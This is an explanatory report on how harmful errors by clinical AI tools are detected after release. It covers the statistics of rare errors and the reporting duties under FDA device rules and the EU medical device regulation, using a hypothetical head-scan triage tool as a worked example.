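# Post-deployment surveillance of errors in clinical AI

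## What counts as a harmful clinical AI error, and why does testing before release miss the rare ones?

Clinical AI is machine-learning software whose output affects patient care. Some products read scans or predict which patients will deteriorate. Newer ones write up consultations or answer clinicians' questions about treatment. Post-deployment surveillance means finding the errors this software makes once hospitals and clinics use it on patients. Regulators have long wanted the same for drugs and older devices, because a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand will usually not show up in a study of one or two thousand.

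The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorized for sale. The September 4, 2026 update had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the list. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and puts 1,230 of the devices in radiology. All but 61 reached the market through the 510(k) route, which is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale and, according to Mesko, requires no new clinical trial.

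The true number is higher. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the list is not comprehensive, since the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI or a large language model, so the count leaves out software that writes notes and gives advice in words.

### How each kind of tool fails

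Image-reading tools look for a finding, such as a bleed inside the skull or a blocked artery. They can miss one that is there or flag one that is not. Many of them only do triage, reordering the radiologist's queue and leaving the diagnosis to the radiologist. In the workflow that *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models, the radiologist reads every scan the tool has marked positive before any it has marked negative. A patient whose bleed the tool misses is therefore worse off than with no tool, because their scan waits behind every flagged scan, including false alarms. Triage can also delay care for patients about whom the software made no mistake. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulated departments that run several triage tools at once and found a risk of later care for people with an urgent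 condition that none of the tools looks for.

Ordinary misses and false alarms are common. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (ICH is intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull) compared three head-scan tools in routine use. The tool with the highest sensitivity, the share of real bleeds found, also raised the most false alarms. The paper cites earlier studies in real clinical conditions that found sensitivity between 92% and 98.1%, and specificity, the share of bleed-free scans correctly left unflagged, between 89.7% and 96%. At those rates, a tool misses roughly 2 to 8 of every 100 bleeds and wrongly flags 4 to 10 of every 100 bleed-free scans. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review, reports that false alarms make up as many as 20–30% of cases in routine use of stroke triage tools, and that clinicians who get too many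 alerts may stop reacting to real ones.

Risk-prediction tools turn vital signs, laboratory results and history from a patient's record into a score, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single error is hard to define for these tools. If a patient with a score of 10% develops sepsis, that does not prove the score wrong, because one in ten patients with that score should develop it. The error shows only across many patients. Errors can also arise because hospitals define a condition differently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the views of an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, gives the example of sepsis models that were trained on one hospital's definition of the condition and did poorly in hospitals that used another.

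An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It can invent text, such as an examination that nobody carried out, or leave something out. Omissions are probably harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Language-model assistants answer free-text questions about diagnosis or dosing, and their wrong answers can read as fluently as correct ones. The FDA thinks generative AI devices may bring risks that older software does not, and in August 2026 it asked for public comment on how to regulate them.

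Misuse can also cause harm, as when a clinician ignores a correct alert or runs a tool on patients its maker didn't intend it for. An appendix to the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), covers misdiagnosis in children by AI "outside intended use". Trusting a tool too much also does damage. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a tool for early Alzheimer's disease that wrongly flags people with unfamiliar accents, and clinicians who believe it over their own memory tests.

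### Errors, near misses and harm

Most wrong AI outputs hurt nobody. A harmful error is a wrong, missing or misleading output that contributed to injury or death. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not, either because someone caught it or by luck.

A comparison of a commercial head-scan tool with radiologists' reports suggests that many AI errors cause no harm. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covered 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. Of 267 known bleeds, the tool missed 33 (12.4%) and the radiologists' reports missed 29 (10.9%). The tool therefore missed one bleed for every 150 scans. But the radiologists had reported all 33 of those bleeds, so any harm would have had to come from delay or false reassurance, and accuracy figures don't measure either. The figures also leave out any bleed that both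 the tool and the report missed, because the expert reviewer looked only at scans on which they disagreed.

"Errors are important only insofar as they portend adverse events," according to *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems*, a plan for studying hospital prescribing software. That is a reasonable basis for costing a system, and it also gives a reason to collect near misses in surveillance, since the same fault may reach a patient next time and near misses are far more numerous than injuries. The Royal College of Radiologists takes a broader view, defining adverse incidents to include events that almost caused an injury and events that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment.

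Three invented events make a fair test of any surveillance system:

- (a) A triage tool misses a bleed on a head scan. A radiologist reads the scan hours late, and the patient is left with a permanent disability.
- (b) An ambient scribe omits a penicillin allergy from a clinic note. A doctor who relies on the note prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.
- (c) A language-model assistant gives a dose ten times too high. A pharmacist catches it before the patient receives any.

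Events (a) and (b) are harmful errors and (c) is a near miss. None of them is obviously an AI error. In (a), the staff see a late diagnosis on a busy night. In (b), they see an allergic reaction, perhaps months after the consultation and in another clinic, and tracing it to the scribe requires comparing the note with what the patient said. In (c), the pharmacist corrects the dose and carries on working. Wrong doses and overlooked allergies are also old problems (the prescribing protocol models both), so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a new cause.

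### How rare is rare?

As a hypothetical example of event (a), suppose one tool triages 1,000,000 head scans a year across 200 hospitals and makes a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000 scans. That would be 100 harmful errors a year nationwide, which most people would consider a serious safety problem.

A single hospital is unlikely to notice the problem, because at 5,000 scans a year it averages one harmful error every two years. If the hospitals are the same size and the errors are independent, about 121 of the 200 will have no errors in a given year, 61 will have one, and 18 will have two or more. A hospital with one error cannot tell from its own records that there were 99 others at the other hospitals.

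Could a study before release have found the problem? Say that each scan has the same probability p of a harmful error. The chance that n scans in a row produce none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a study that saw no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any error rate above the limit p would have produced at least one error in n cases more than 95% of the time. The limit therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives exactly p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small early trials. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

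This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, because such a series does not mean zero risk. They gave the rule as valid for more than 30 patients.

A study of 1,500 scans is a respectable size, but at the fictional tool's true rate, the chance of finding no harmful errors is 0.9999 to the power of 1,500, or 86%. A clean result would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times the true rate. A tool with a rate of 1 in 500 would make 2,000 harmful errors a year in national use, and researchers could not, with the usual confidence, use a study of this size to distinguish it from a perfect tool. At the fictional tool's true rate, a study would need about 30,000 scans to have a 95% chance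 of finding even one harmful error.

| Scans in the study | Chance of seeing no harmful error, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Rates a clean result would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 96% | above 1 in 125 |
| 682 | 93% | above 1 in 227 |
| 1,500 | 86% | above 1 in 500 |
| 4,946 | 61% | above 1 in 1,649 |
| 30,000 | 5% | above 1 in 10,000 |

Three of these sample sizes come from real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* had 375 patients, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* had 682, and the figure of 4,946 comes from the 18-hospital comparison. These sizes were reasonable for the studies' purpose, which was to measure how often a tool finds a bleed. A few hundred scans can measure that fairly well, particularly when many of the patients have a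 bleed, as 63% did in the smallest study. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) make the same point about drug trials in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They observe that most studies designed to show that a treatment works are too small to settle questions about its harms.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that someone follows every patient long enough to learn whether an error caused harm. No study that runs a tool on stored scans can observe a harmful error, whatever the study's size, because the output never reached anyone treating the patient. Few studies follow patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three devices had results on outcomes such as death or readmission.

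### Why a bigger study would not be enough

After release, the number of scans is no longer the obstacle. The 200 hospitals together process 30,000 scans in about eleven days, while one of them alone would need six years. A manufacturer could in principle run a trial of that size before release, but it would still leave gaps.

One difficulty is the background rate. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 person-years in all, with no case of liver failure. The rule of three excludes a rate above 1 in 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the drug could increase the risk almost a hundredfold without a case appearing among these patients. The fictional tool presents the same difficulty because radiologists read some bleeds late even without AI.

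Testing can also miss errors in subgroups, because the rule applies to each subgroup separately, using its smaller number of scans. If 150 of the 1,500 scans came from children, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above 1 in 50 for children.

The rule also holds only if future patients, scanners and habits of use resemble those in the study, and often they do not. Rotalinti and colleagues describe several causes of drift, a change over time in a tool's inputs or accuracy: new kinds of patients, new equipment, a disease that becomes more or less common, and a revised diagnostic standard. In one of their examples, a software update to a mammography machine subtly changed the images that a breast-screening tool analysed. The recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled, although the AI itself had not changed. A trial before release could not have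 caught this fault, however many women took part, because the update had not yet happened.

Part of the search therefore has to happen while the tool is in use. Passive surveillance collects the reports that people choose or are required to send. The law requires device makers to send some of these reports, but long experience with drugs and devices suggests that most harmful events are never reported. Active surveillance means searching records, logs or samples for errors without waiting for a report. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to do both. It says staff should report incidents through the hospital's own system and to the national regulator, and departments should regularly check AI outputs against pathology results or patient outcomes and track discordance, meaning disagreement between the AI output and a later human reading, test or outcome. In the United States, ECRI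 (2026), a nonprofit that works on the safety of care, announced on December 3 that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

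## What do the FDA's device rules require to be reported?

In the United States, most of the duty to report comes from Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 803). It applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and "device user facilities", which are mainly hospitals (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Under Part 803, an FDA device report covers a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. Part 803 has no separate provisions for AI, so the same wording applies to a head-scan tool and a hospital bed. It covers only medical devices, which excludes some software that writes notes or gives advice.

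### What makes an event reportable

A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device may have caused or contributed to it. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody this time. The duty begins when the company has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests such an event, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules. The source could be a phone call from a hospital, a journal article or a lawsuit.

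The rules define most of the terms in that test broadly. A device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was, or may have been, a factor in it, including through failure, malfunction, poor design, faulty manufacture, labelling or user error. User error matters a good deal for AI. If a doctor misreads a correct alert, or uses an adult tool on a child, and the patient suffers a serious injury as a result, the event is reportable even though the software worked as designed.

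A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently impairs or damages the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment or damage. Trivial damage does not count, even if it is permanent. A few hours' delay or an unnecessary second scan counts only if it leads to a serious injury.

"Reasonably suggests" is a low bar. Under the regulation, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, "professional, scientific, or medical facts, observations, or opinions" may be enough. However, a company or hospital need not report if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device played no part. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify. Whoever relies on this exception must keep the information behind the decision on file.

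The deadline runs from the day the company or hospital "becomes aware" of a reportable event. eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) defines this as when someone there acquires information that reasonably suggests such an event has occurred. At a manufacturer, this can normally be any employee, including a sales representative who hears about a missed bleed. At a hospital, it must be a member of the medical personnel, either employed or formally affiliated. Because the definition requires a person to acquire the information, a manufacturer is probably not yet aware of a missed bleed if the only evidence is a log on its server that nobody has looked at.

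That leaves "malfunction", which is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling. This definition is easy to apply to an infusion pump that stops pumping, but much harder to apply to a tool with a labelled sensitivity of 95%, because that figure implies the tool will miss some bleeds.

### Who must report, and how fast

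| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and reportable malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days in urgent cases |
| User facilities: hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centers, outpatient diagnostic and treatment centers | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
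| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| | Reportable malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Physicians' offices, individual clinicians, patients and families | Nothing, though they may report voluntarily | FDA or the manufacturer | None |

The five-day deadline applies when the manufacturer learns, perhaps from an analysis of trends, that an event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for five-day reports. Distributors only have to keep records. User facilities that have sent reports during the year must also send the FDA an annual summary.

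A hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Its staff may tell the maker or the FDA, and openFDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* lists health professionals, patients and consumers as voluntary reporters. But a near miss reaches the FDA through the mandatory system only if the maker learns of it and considers it a reportable malfunction. The exemption for physicians' offices may also matter more as AI moves out of hospitals. A family doctor who uses a diagnostic tool in the office has none of a hospital's reporting duties, although an outpatient imaging center has all of them.

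The manufacturer does most of the investigating. Under the rules in the eCFR, it must investigate each event, evaluate its cause and fill in whatever the hospital's report left out, including anything it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. A manufacturer that hears of a missed bleed should therefore ask for the scan and run it again. Reporting is not an admission of fault, and both the manufacturer and the hospital may deny that the device was to blame. Manufacturers do not always report on time. Nearly 30% of reports between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates, according to Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

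### Summary reports, corrections and complaints

Since 2018 the FDA has let manufacturers of many device types combine malfunctions of the same kind into a single quarterly summary report. Manufacturers must still individually report deaths, serious injuries, and any kind of malfunction they have not reported for that device before. Each summary states how many events it covers, so counting reports instead of events undercounts malfunctions. An older summary program ran from 1997 to 2019. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files* (MDR means "medical device report"), its reports are not in the agency's main public database, though the FDA has since posted them separately.

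Part 806 of the same regulations covers corrections and removals. A manufacturer or importer that corrects a device or removes it from use must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting, if the aim is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a legal violation that may create one. It need not repeat a report it has already made under Part 803. A correction includes repairing, modifying or relabelling a device without moving it elsewhere, so a software patch sent to hospitals can be one. For AI, this leaves a lot to the maker's judgment, since a company that retrains its model might describe the new version as a fix for missed bleeds or as a routine improvement in accuracy that needs no report. If the maker decides that a correction needs no report, it must keep a written justification.

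Many of these reports begin as complaints. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, requires manufacturers to follow the international quality standard ISO 13485, with some American additions. Under that standard, a complaint is any written, electronic or spoken allegation of a deficiency in a marketed device, including its safety, performance or usability. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint, decide whether it requires a report under Part 803, and keep records of any investigation. If a radiologist emails the manufacturer that its tool missed a finding, that email is a complaint, even if the radiologist meant it only as feedback.

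### Must anyone measure accuracy after release?

No general FDA rule requires the maker of an AI device to measure how accurate the device is in use. The closest requirement is in the quality standard, which requires manufacturers to gather and analyze information both during and after production. That could mean comparing the tool's output with the final diagnosis for a sample of patients every month, or it could mean counting complaints. The standard does not prescribe a method, a sample size or a level of accuracy at which the maker must act.

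Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order surveillance of a particular moderate- or high-risk device in certain cases, such as when its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences or when the agency expects significant use in children. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and normally 15 months to begin. The FDA can require up to 36 months of surveillance, or longer in some pediatric cases. A well-designed order could require the measurements that the general rules leave out, but the agency decides whether to issue one and usually needs some reason for concern.

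The FDA can also require a study as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, but nearly all the listed AI devices came through the 510(k) route instead. For some device types, the agency sets "special controls", requirements that every product of the type must meet. The special controls for triage software require testing before clearance and a summary of the results in the labelling, but they do not require the maker to repeat the tests once the software is in use.

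In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt certain products, including triage tools, from premarket 510(k) review if the maker had a suitable plan for monitoring them after release. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition would have let makers decide what monitoring the risk called for, without giving the agency a way to evaluate their plans. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, saying that nobody may know the patient's true condition until after the output has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

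The FDA had grounds for keeping the review. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) application under one detection-software code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. But its point about radiologists is also a reason against relying on reports after release. If users cannot tell that an output was wrong, they will not complain about it, and the maker may have nothing to investigate. The exemption question may still be open, since a Federal Register notice on it appeared in September 2026. However, a 510(k) exemption would not by itself remove the duty to report under Part 803.

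### What the AI guidance adds

The FDA has written at more length about monitoring AI in its guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices recommends what companies should include in a marketing application and how they should design, deploy and maintain the product, and encourages them to plan for monitoring performance. Companies can meet the legal requirements in other ways, and the FDA said the recommendations would apply once the guidance was final.

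It still appears to be a draft. MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the agency's secondary list for fiscal year 2026, to be completed if resources allowed. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the device center's running list of announcements, shows no final version between late May and late November 2026. FDA finished another document from the same secondary list, on human factors.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree certain future updates with the FDA in advance, along with the tests each update must pass, and then release them without a new application. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a final version on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The guidance is only advice, but Congress wrote the plans into statute in 2022, and a manufacturer that uses its plan to skip a new application must keep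 to the terms the FDA authorized. A plan may include monitoring in use, but its main purpose is to check the next version before release, and a manufacturer that never intends to update its tool does not need one. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists separate guidance on change plans for all devices among the agency's priorities.

The names of these documents may have changed. Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, according to a banner on the FDA's recall notice *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026).

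### Is MAUDE still the live database?

The public can read FDA device reports in the MAUDE database. The agency receives over two million reports a year. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes the contents: the product, the type of event, codes for the device problem and the patient's injury, and free-text accounts from the reporter and the manufacturer. The FDA removes details that would identify patients. No field on that page marks a device as AI, so researchers have to search by product name or product code, a three-letter label for each type of device.

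A record in MAUDE is an allegation, and several records may describe the same event. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient each report it, the database holds four records. The FDA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a device causes harm or to compare devices, because many events go unreported, nobody has verified the cause of most of those in the database, and the data don't include how many times people used the device.

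The FDA is replacing MAUDE, but sources disagree about how far the move has progressed. On March 11, 2026, the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It planned to add device reports and replace MAUDE by the end of May. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a trade guide dated June 4, describes the move as complete. In late July, however, the FDA was still saying that MAUDE data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026, and it still offered monthly MAUDE files, with about 1.4 million records for the year so far. MAUDE was therefore probably still in use then, even if some data had already moved. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, AEMS was expected to offer device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search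 covers ten years, and the new system does not change what companies must report.

### A missed bleed under the rules

In test event (a), the triage tool missed a bleed, which left a patient permanently disabled. The tool is clearly a device, because FDA has a device category for radiology triage software (product code QAS, class II, meaning moderate risk). FDA defines this software as helping prioritize urgent scans and providing no other information from the image. The injury is serious because the disability is permanent.

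The tool may well have been a factor, which is all the rule requires, because the scan waited behind others that the tool had flagged. This is true even though the tool gave no diagnosis and, as its maker could point out, the radiologist was always going to read the scan. A decision not to report might be justified, with the reasons on file, if the hospital's records showed that the radiologist would have opened the scan no earlier without the tool, or if a neurologist concluded that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

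Whether the miss was a malfunction is harder to decide, because the definition can be read two ways. If the label gives a sensitivity of 95%, a tool that misses 5 bleeds in every 100 is meeting its specification, so a single miss could be considered no malfunction. But the tool was meant to flag this bleed and did not, so it could also be said to have failed to "perform as intended". The maker does not need to decide this for event (a), because a serious injury is reportable even without a malfunction.

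Whether a miss counts as a malfunction when the tool is performing as labelled matters a great deal for misses that do no harm. In the 18-hospital comparison, about 5.4% of scans showed a bleed. At that rate, the fictional tool's 1,000,000 scans a year would include 54,000 bleeds, and it would miss 2,700 of them while performing as labelled. Only 100 of its errors a year are harmful. A maker that counted the misses as malfunctions might have to report most of the 2,700, individually or in summaries, while a maker that didn't would report at most the 100 harmful errors. FDA guidance presumes that a malfunction that has contributed to a serious injury is likely to do so again, but this applies only if the miss counts as a malfunction.

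Even a lenient manufacturer would have to consider whether the tool had malfunctioned if its sensitivity fell below the labelled figure. A hospital with 5,000 scans a year would see about 270 bleeds and, at that sensitivity, expect the tool to miss 13 or 14. More than 20 misses would happen by chance in only about one year in thirty, so that many would be a reason to investigate. But someone would have to count the misses, and no general rule makes anyone responsible for doing so.

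Suppose a hospital radiologist realizes on Monday, June 1, 2026 that the tool failed to flag the scan and that the delay may have contributed to the disability. The hospital then has 10 work days, until June 15, to report to the manufacturer. It does not have to send the FDA an individual report, though it would if the patient had died. If the manufacturer first hears of the case on June 15, it has until July 15 to report to the FDA, which may therefore learn of the injury 44 days after the hospital did. If the manufacturer found that a faulty update was causing misses at all 200 hospitals and that it had to act to prevent substantial harm, it would have to report to the FDA within 5 work days of that discovery. It would also have to report a patch for the fault under Part 806, unless it had already given the FDA the same information.

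All of these dates depend on what the radiologist realized on June 1. A radiologist who sees only a late diagnosis, and has no reason to check what the tool did, has not become aware of a reportable event. The hospital then doesn't have to report anything, the manufacturer hears nothing, and neither has broken a rule.

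## What do the EU's device and AI rules require to be reported?

The European Union also makes manufacturers responsible for most reporting. Its medical device regulation, the EU MDR, covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The main difference from the US rules is that every manufacturer must look for problems with its products after sale, as well as report the ones it hears about. A second law, the AI Act, will add duties for both hospitals and manufacturers, but it requires fewer incident reports about medical devices than about other high-risk AI.

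### Incidents and serious incidents

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines an "incident" as a malfunction of a device on the market, or a deterioration in its characteristics or performance. The term also covers undesirable side-effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and use errors caused by ergonomic features, such as a confusing screen.

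An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, even a temporary one, or a serious threat to public health.

The word "indirectly" matters most for clinical AI. A head-scan tool never touches the patient, so it can cause harm only by leading a doctor to read a scan late or trust a wrong result. A wrong or delayed diagnosis can therefore make an incident serious, even though the injury comes from an untreated bleed.

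The phrase "might have led" covers near misses. If a dosing assistant that qualifies as a device malfunctions and outputs a tenfold overdose, as in test event (c), the maker may have to report a serious incident even though the pharmacist caught the error. The US rules cover a near miss only if it counts as a reportable malfunction.

The EU's definition of an incident covers fewer user errors than the US reporting rules do. In the United States, a doctor's misreading of a correct alert is reportable if it contributes to a serious injury, whereas in the EU it is an incident only if the design or the maker's instructions helped to cause the misreading. Makers may find that hard to judge from a complaint with no more detail than "the doctor overlooked the alert".

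The main guidance on these terms is MDCG 2023-3, a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities and the European Commission. The group released a second revision on January 7, 2025 (Van Garsse, 2025, *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*). Under the guidance, the decision to report depends on whether an incident occurred, whether it led or might have led to a serious outcome, and whether a causal link with the device is at least reasonably possible. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities helped write it, so a maker that departs from it needs a good reason.

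### How fast the manufacturer must report

The general deadline is 15 calendar days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. It drops to 10 days for a death or an "unanticipated" serious deterioration in health, and to 2 days for a serious public health threat. These are outer limits, and the manufacturer must report immediately once it has established that a causal link is reasonably possible.

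A public health threat is an event that could create an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may need prompt action. A software update that made a triage tool miss bleeds at 200 hospitals at once could well qualify.

A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it on time, and it may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it has little excuse for waiting until an investigation is over. It must then investigate and send the authority a final report with its findings. It must also report any field safety corrective action, which is a step such as a recall or software fix that reduces the risk of a serious incident. Except in urgent cases, it must report the action before taking it, whereas US rules allow 10 working days after the action starts.

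A maker does not have to individually report expected side-effects that it has clearly documented and quantified. It may also combine similar incidents in periodic summaries if they are common and well documented, or if it has already found their cause or begun to correct it. The authorities must agree to the format and frequency of these summaries.

Hospitals have no general duty under the EU MDR to report incidents. The regulation requires member states to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, and some countries, including Germany and France, require professionals to report. An authority that receives such a report must pass it to the manufacturer, which then either files its own report or explains why the incident is not reportable. If the authority disagrees, it can require the manufacturer to file a report.

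### Trends in lesser incidents

Under Article 88, manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable risks. Manufacturers measure the increase against the frequency they themselves said was foreseeable. They also choose the statistical method and the observation period, and specify both in their surveillance plans.

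Suppose the fictional head-scan tool handles the same 1,000,000 scans a year in European hospitals, with 54,000 bleeds and a stated sensitivity of 95%. In an average month, it would miss 225 of 4,500 bleeds, and chance would move that number by about 15 either way (one standard deviation). If sensitivity fell to 94%, the expected number of misses would rise to 270. At 95% sensitivity, chance would produce that many misses in fewer than one month in 500, so a drop of one percentage point would stand out within about a month.

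But that calculation assumes the maker knows about every miss. If users complained about only 1 miss in 20, the maker would expect about 11 complaints a month before the drop and 13 or 14 after it, and ordinary variation would hide the difference. Article 88 requires the maker to report a trend, but whether the maker can detect one depends on the data it collects.

### The duty to look for problems

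Articles 83 to 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation cover the collection of data on devices after they reach the market. Every manufacturer must run a surveillance system suited to "actively and systematically gathering, recording and analysing relevant data" on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. The US has no general rule that states this requirement as directly. A company that only counted complaints about its AI tool would struggle to argue that it was gathering data actively.

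The surveillance system follows a written plan, which must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefit and risk. A maker might, for example, plan a review if measured sensitivity falls below 93%. The regulation does not set this threshold or the number of scans the maker must check. It requires only that the surveillance system be proportionate to the device's risk class and appropriate to its type.

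The coordination group published MDCG 2025-10 on December 19, 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-10* (2026) describes it as the group's first dedicated guidance on these surveillance systems. The guidance sets out how the surveillance plan should fit into the rest of a company's quality system. It also explains what "proactive" collection means, a point that Casus Consulting singles out. For a head-scan tool, the obvious proactive step would be to compare its outputs with radiologists' final reports. But those reports belong to the hospitals, and the EU MDR does not require hospitals to share them with the maker.

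The results go into a periodic report, and its timing depends on the device's risk class:

| Device class | Report | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest risk) | Post-market surveillance report | When necessary |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. A tool that detects bleeds in the head should arguably be in at least class IIb, which requires a yearly report.

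The periodic safety update report must give the volume of sales, an estimate of the size of the population using the device and, "where practicable", how often people use it. MAUDE lacks this denominator for calculating error rates. Counting uses should be practicable for most AI software, since a server can count the scans it processes. The maker could then divide the number of known harmful errors by the number of scans to get at least a minimum rate.

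Under EU rules, reports on class III and implantable devices go to the notified body, the organization that certifies the device, and are available to national authorities. For other devices, the notified body has access to the reports, but national authorities see them only on request. Researchers and hospitals have no general right to read them.

### Where the reports go now

Manufacturers report serious incidents on a standard form, the Manufacturer Incident Report. Version 7.3.1 became mandatory on May 1, 2026, according to Casus Consulting. For now, manufacturers send the form to the authority of the country where the incident happened, through whatever channel that country uses.

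Reporting was meant to be more centralized under the regulation. Reports would go into EUDAMED, the EU's device database, which would forward each one automatically to the right authority, and the Commission would monitor the combined data for signals of new risks. BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian authority, lists the modules that became compulsory on May 28, 2026. They are the registers of companies, devices and certificates, and a module for the authorities' own inspections. The module for incident reports, known as the vigilance module, is not among them, and RegDesk, a supplier of regulatory software, describes it as still under development.

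Around the turn of 2026, Kemp, writing in a newsletter for the British diagnostics industry, expected an audit of the vigilance module to run until the third quarter of 2026 and mandatory use to begin in the first quarter of 2027. That schedule now looks tight, because the European Commission says a module becomes mandatory six months after an official notice that it works. A start by the end of March 2027 would have needed a notice by the end of September 2026.

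Reports about older products may face an extra delay. A device whose last units went on sale before May 28, 2026 does not normally need an entry in the device register. However, once the vigilance module is mandatory, the maker must register such a device before filing a report about it, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This could affect a hospital that still runs an old version of an AI tool.

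The missing vigilance module matters a great deal for rare errors because each country may see only a few. If hospitals across all 27 member states used the fictional tool, its 100 harmful errors a year would average fewer than four per country, even if hospitals reported every one. A small country might see none for years. National authorities can coordinate over a cluster of incidents in several countries, but someone has to notice it first, and until the module is in use, the maker may be the only party that receives all the reports. The public cannot search the reports because Europe has no equivalent of MAUDE.

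### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to AI in many industries. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by a notified body. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

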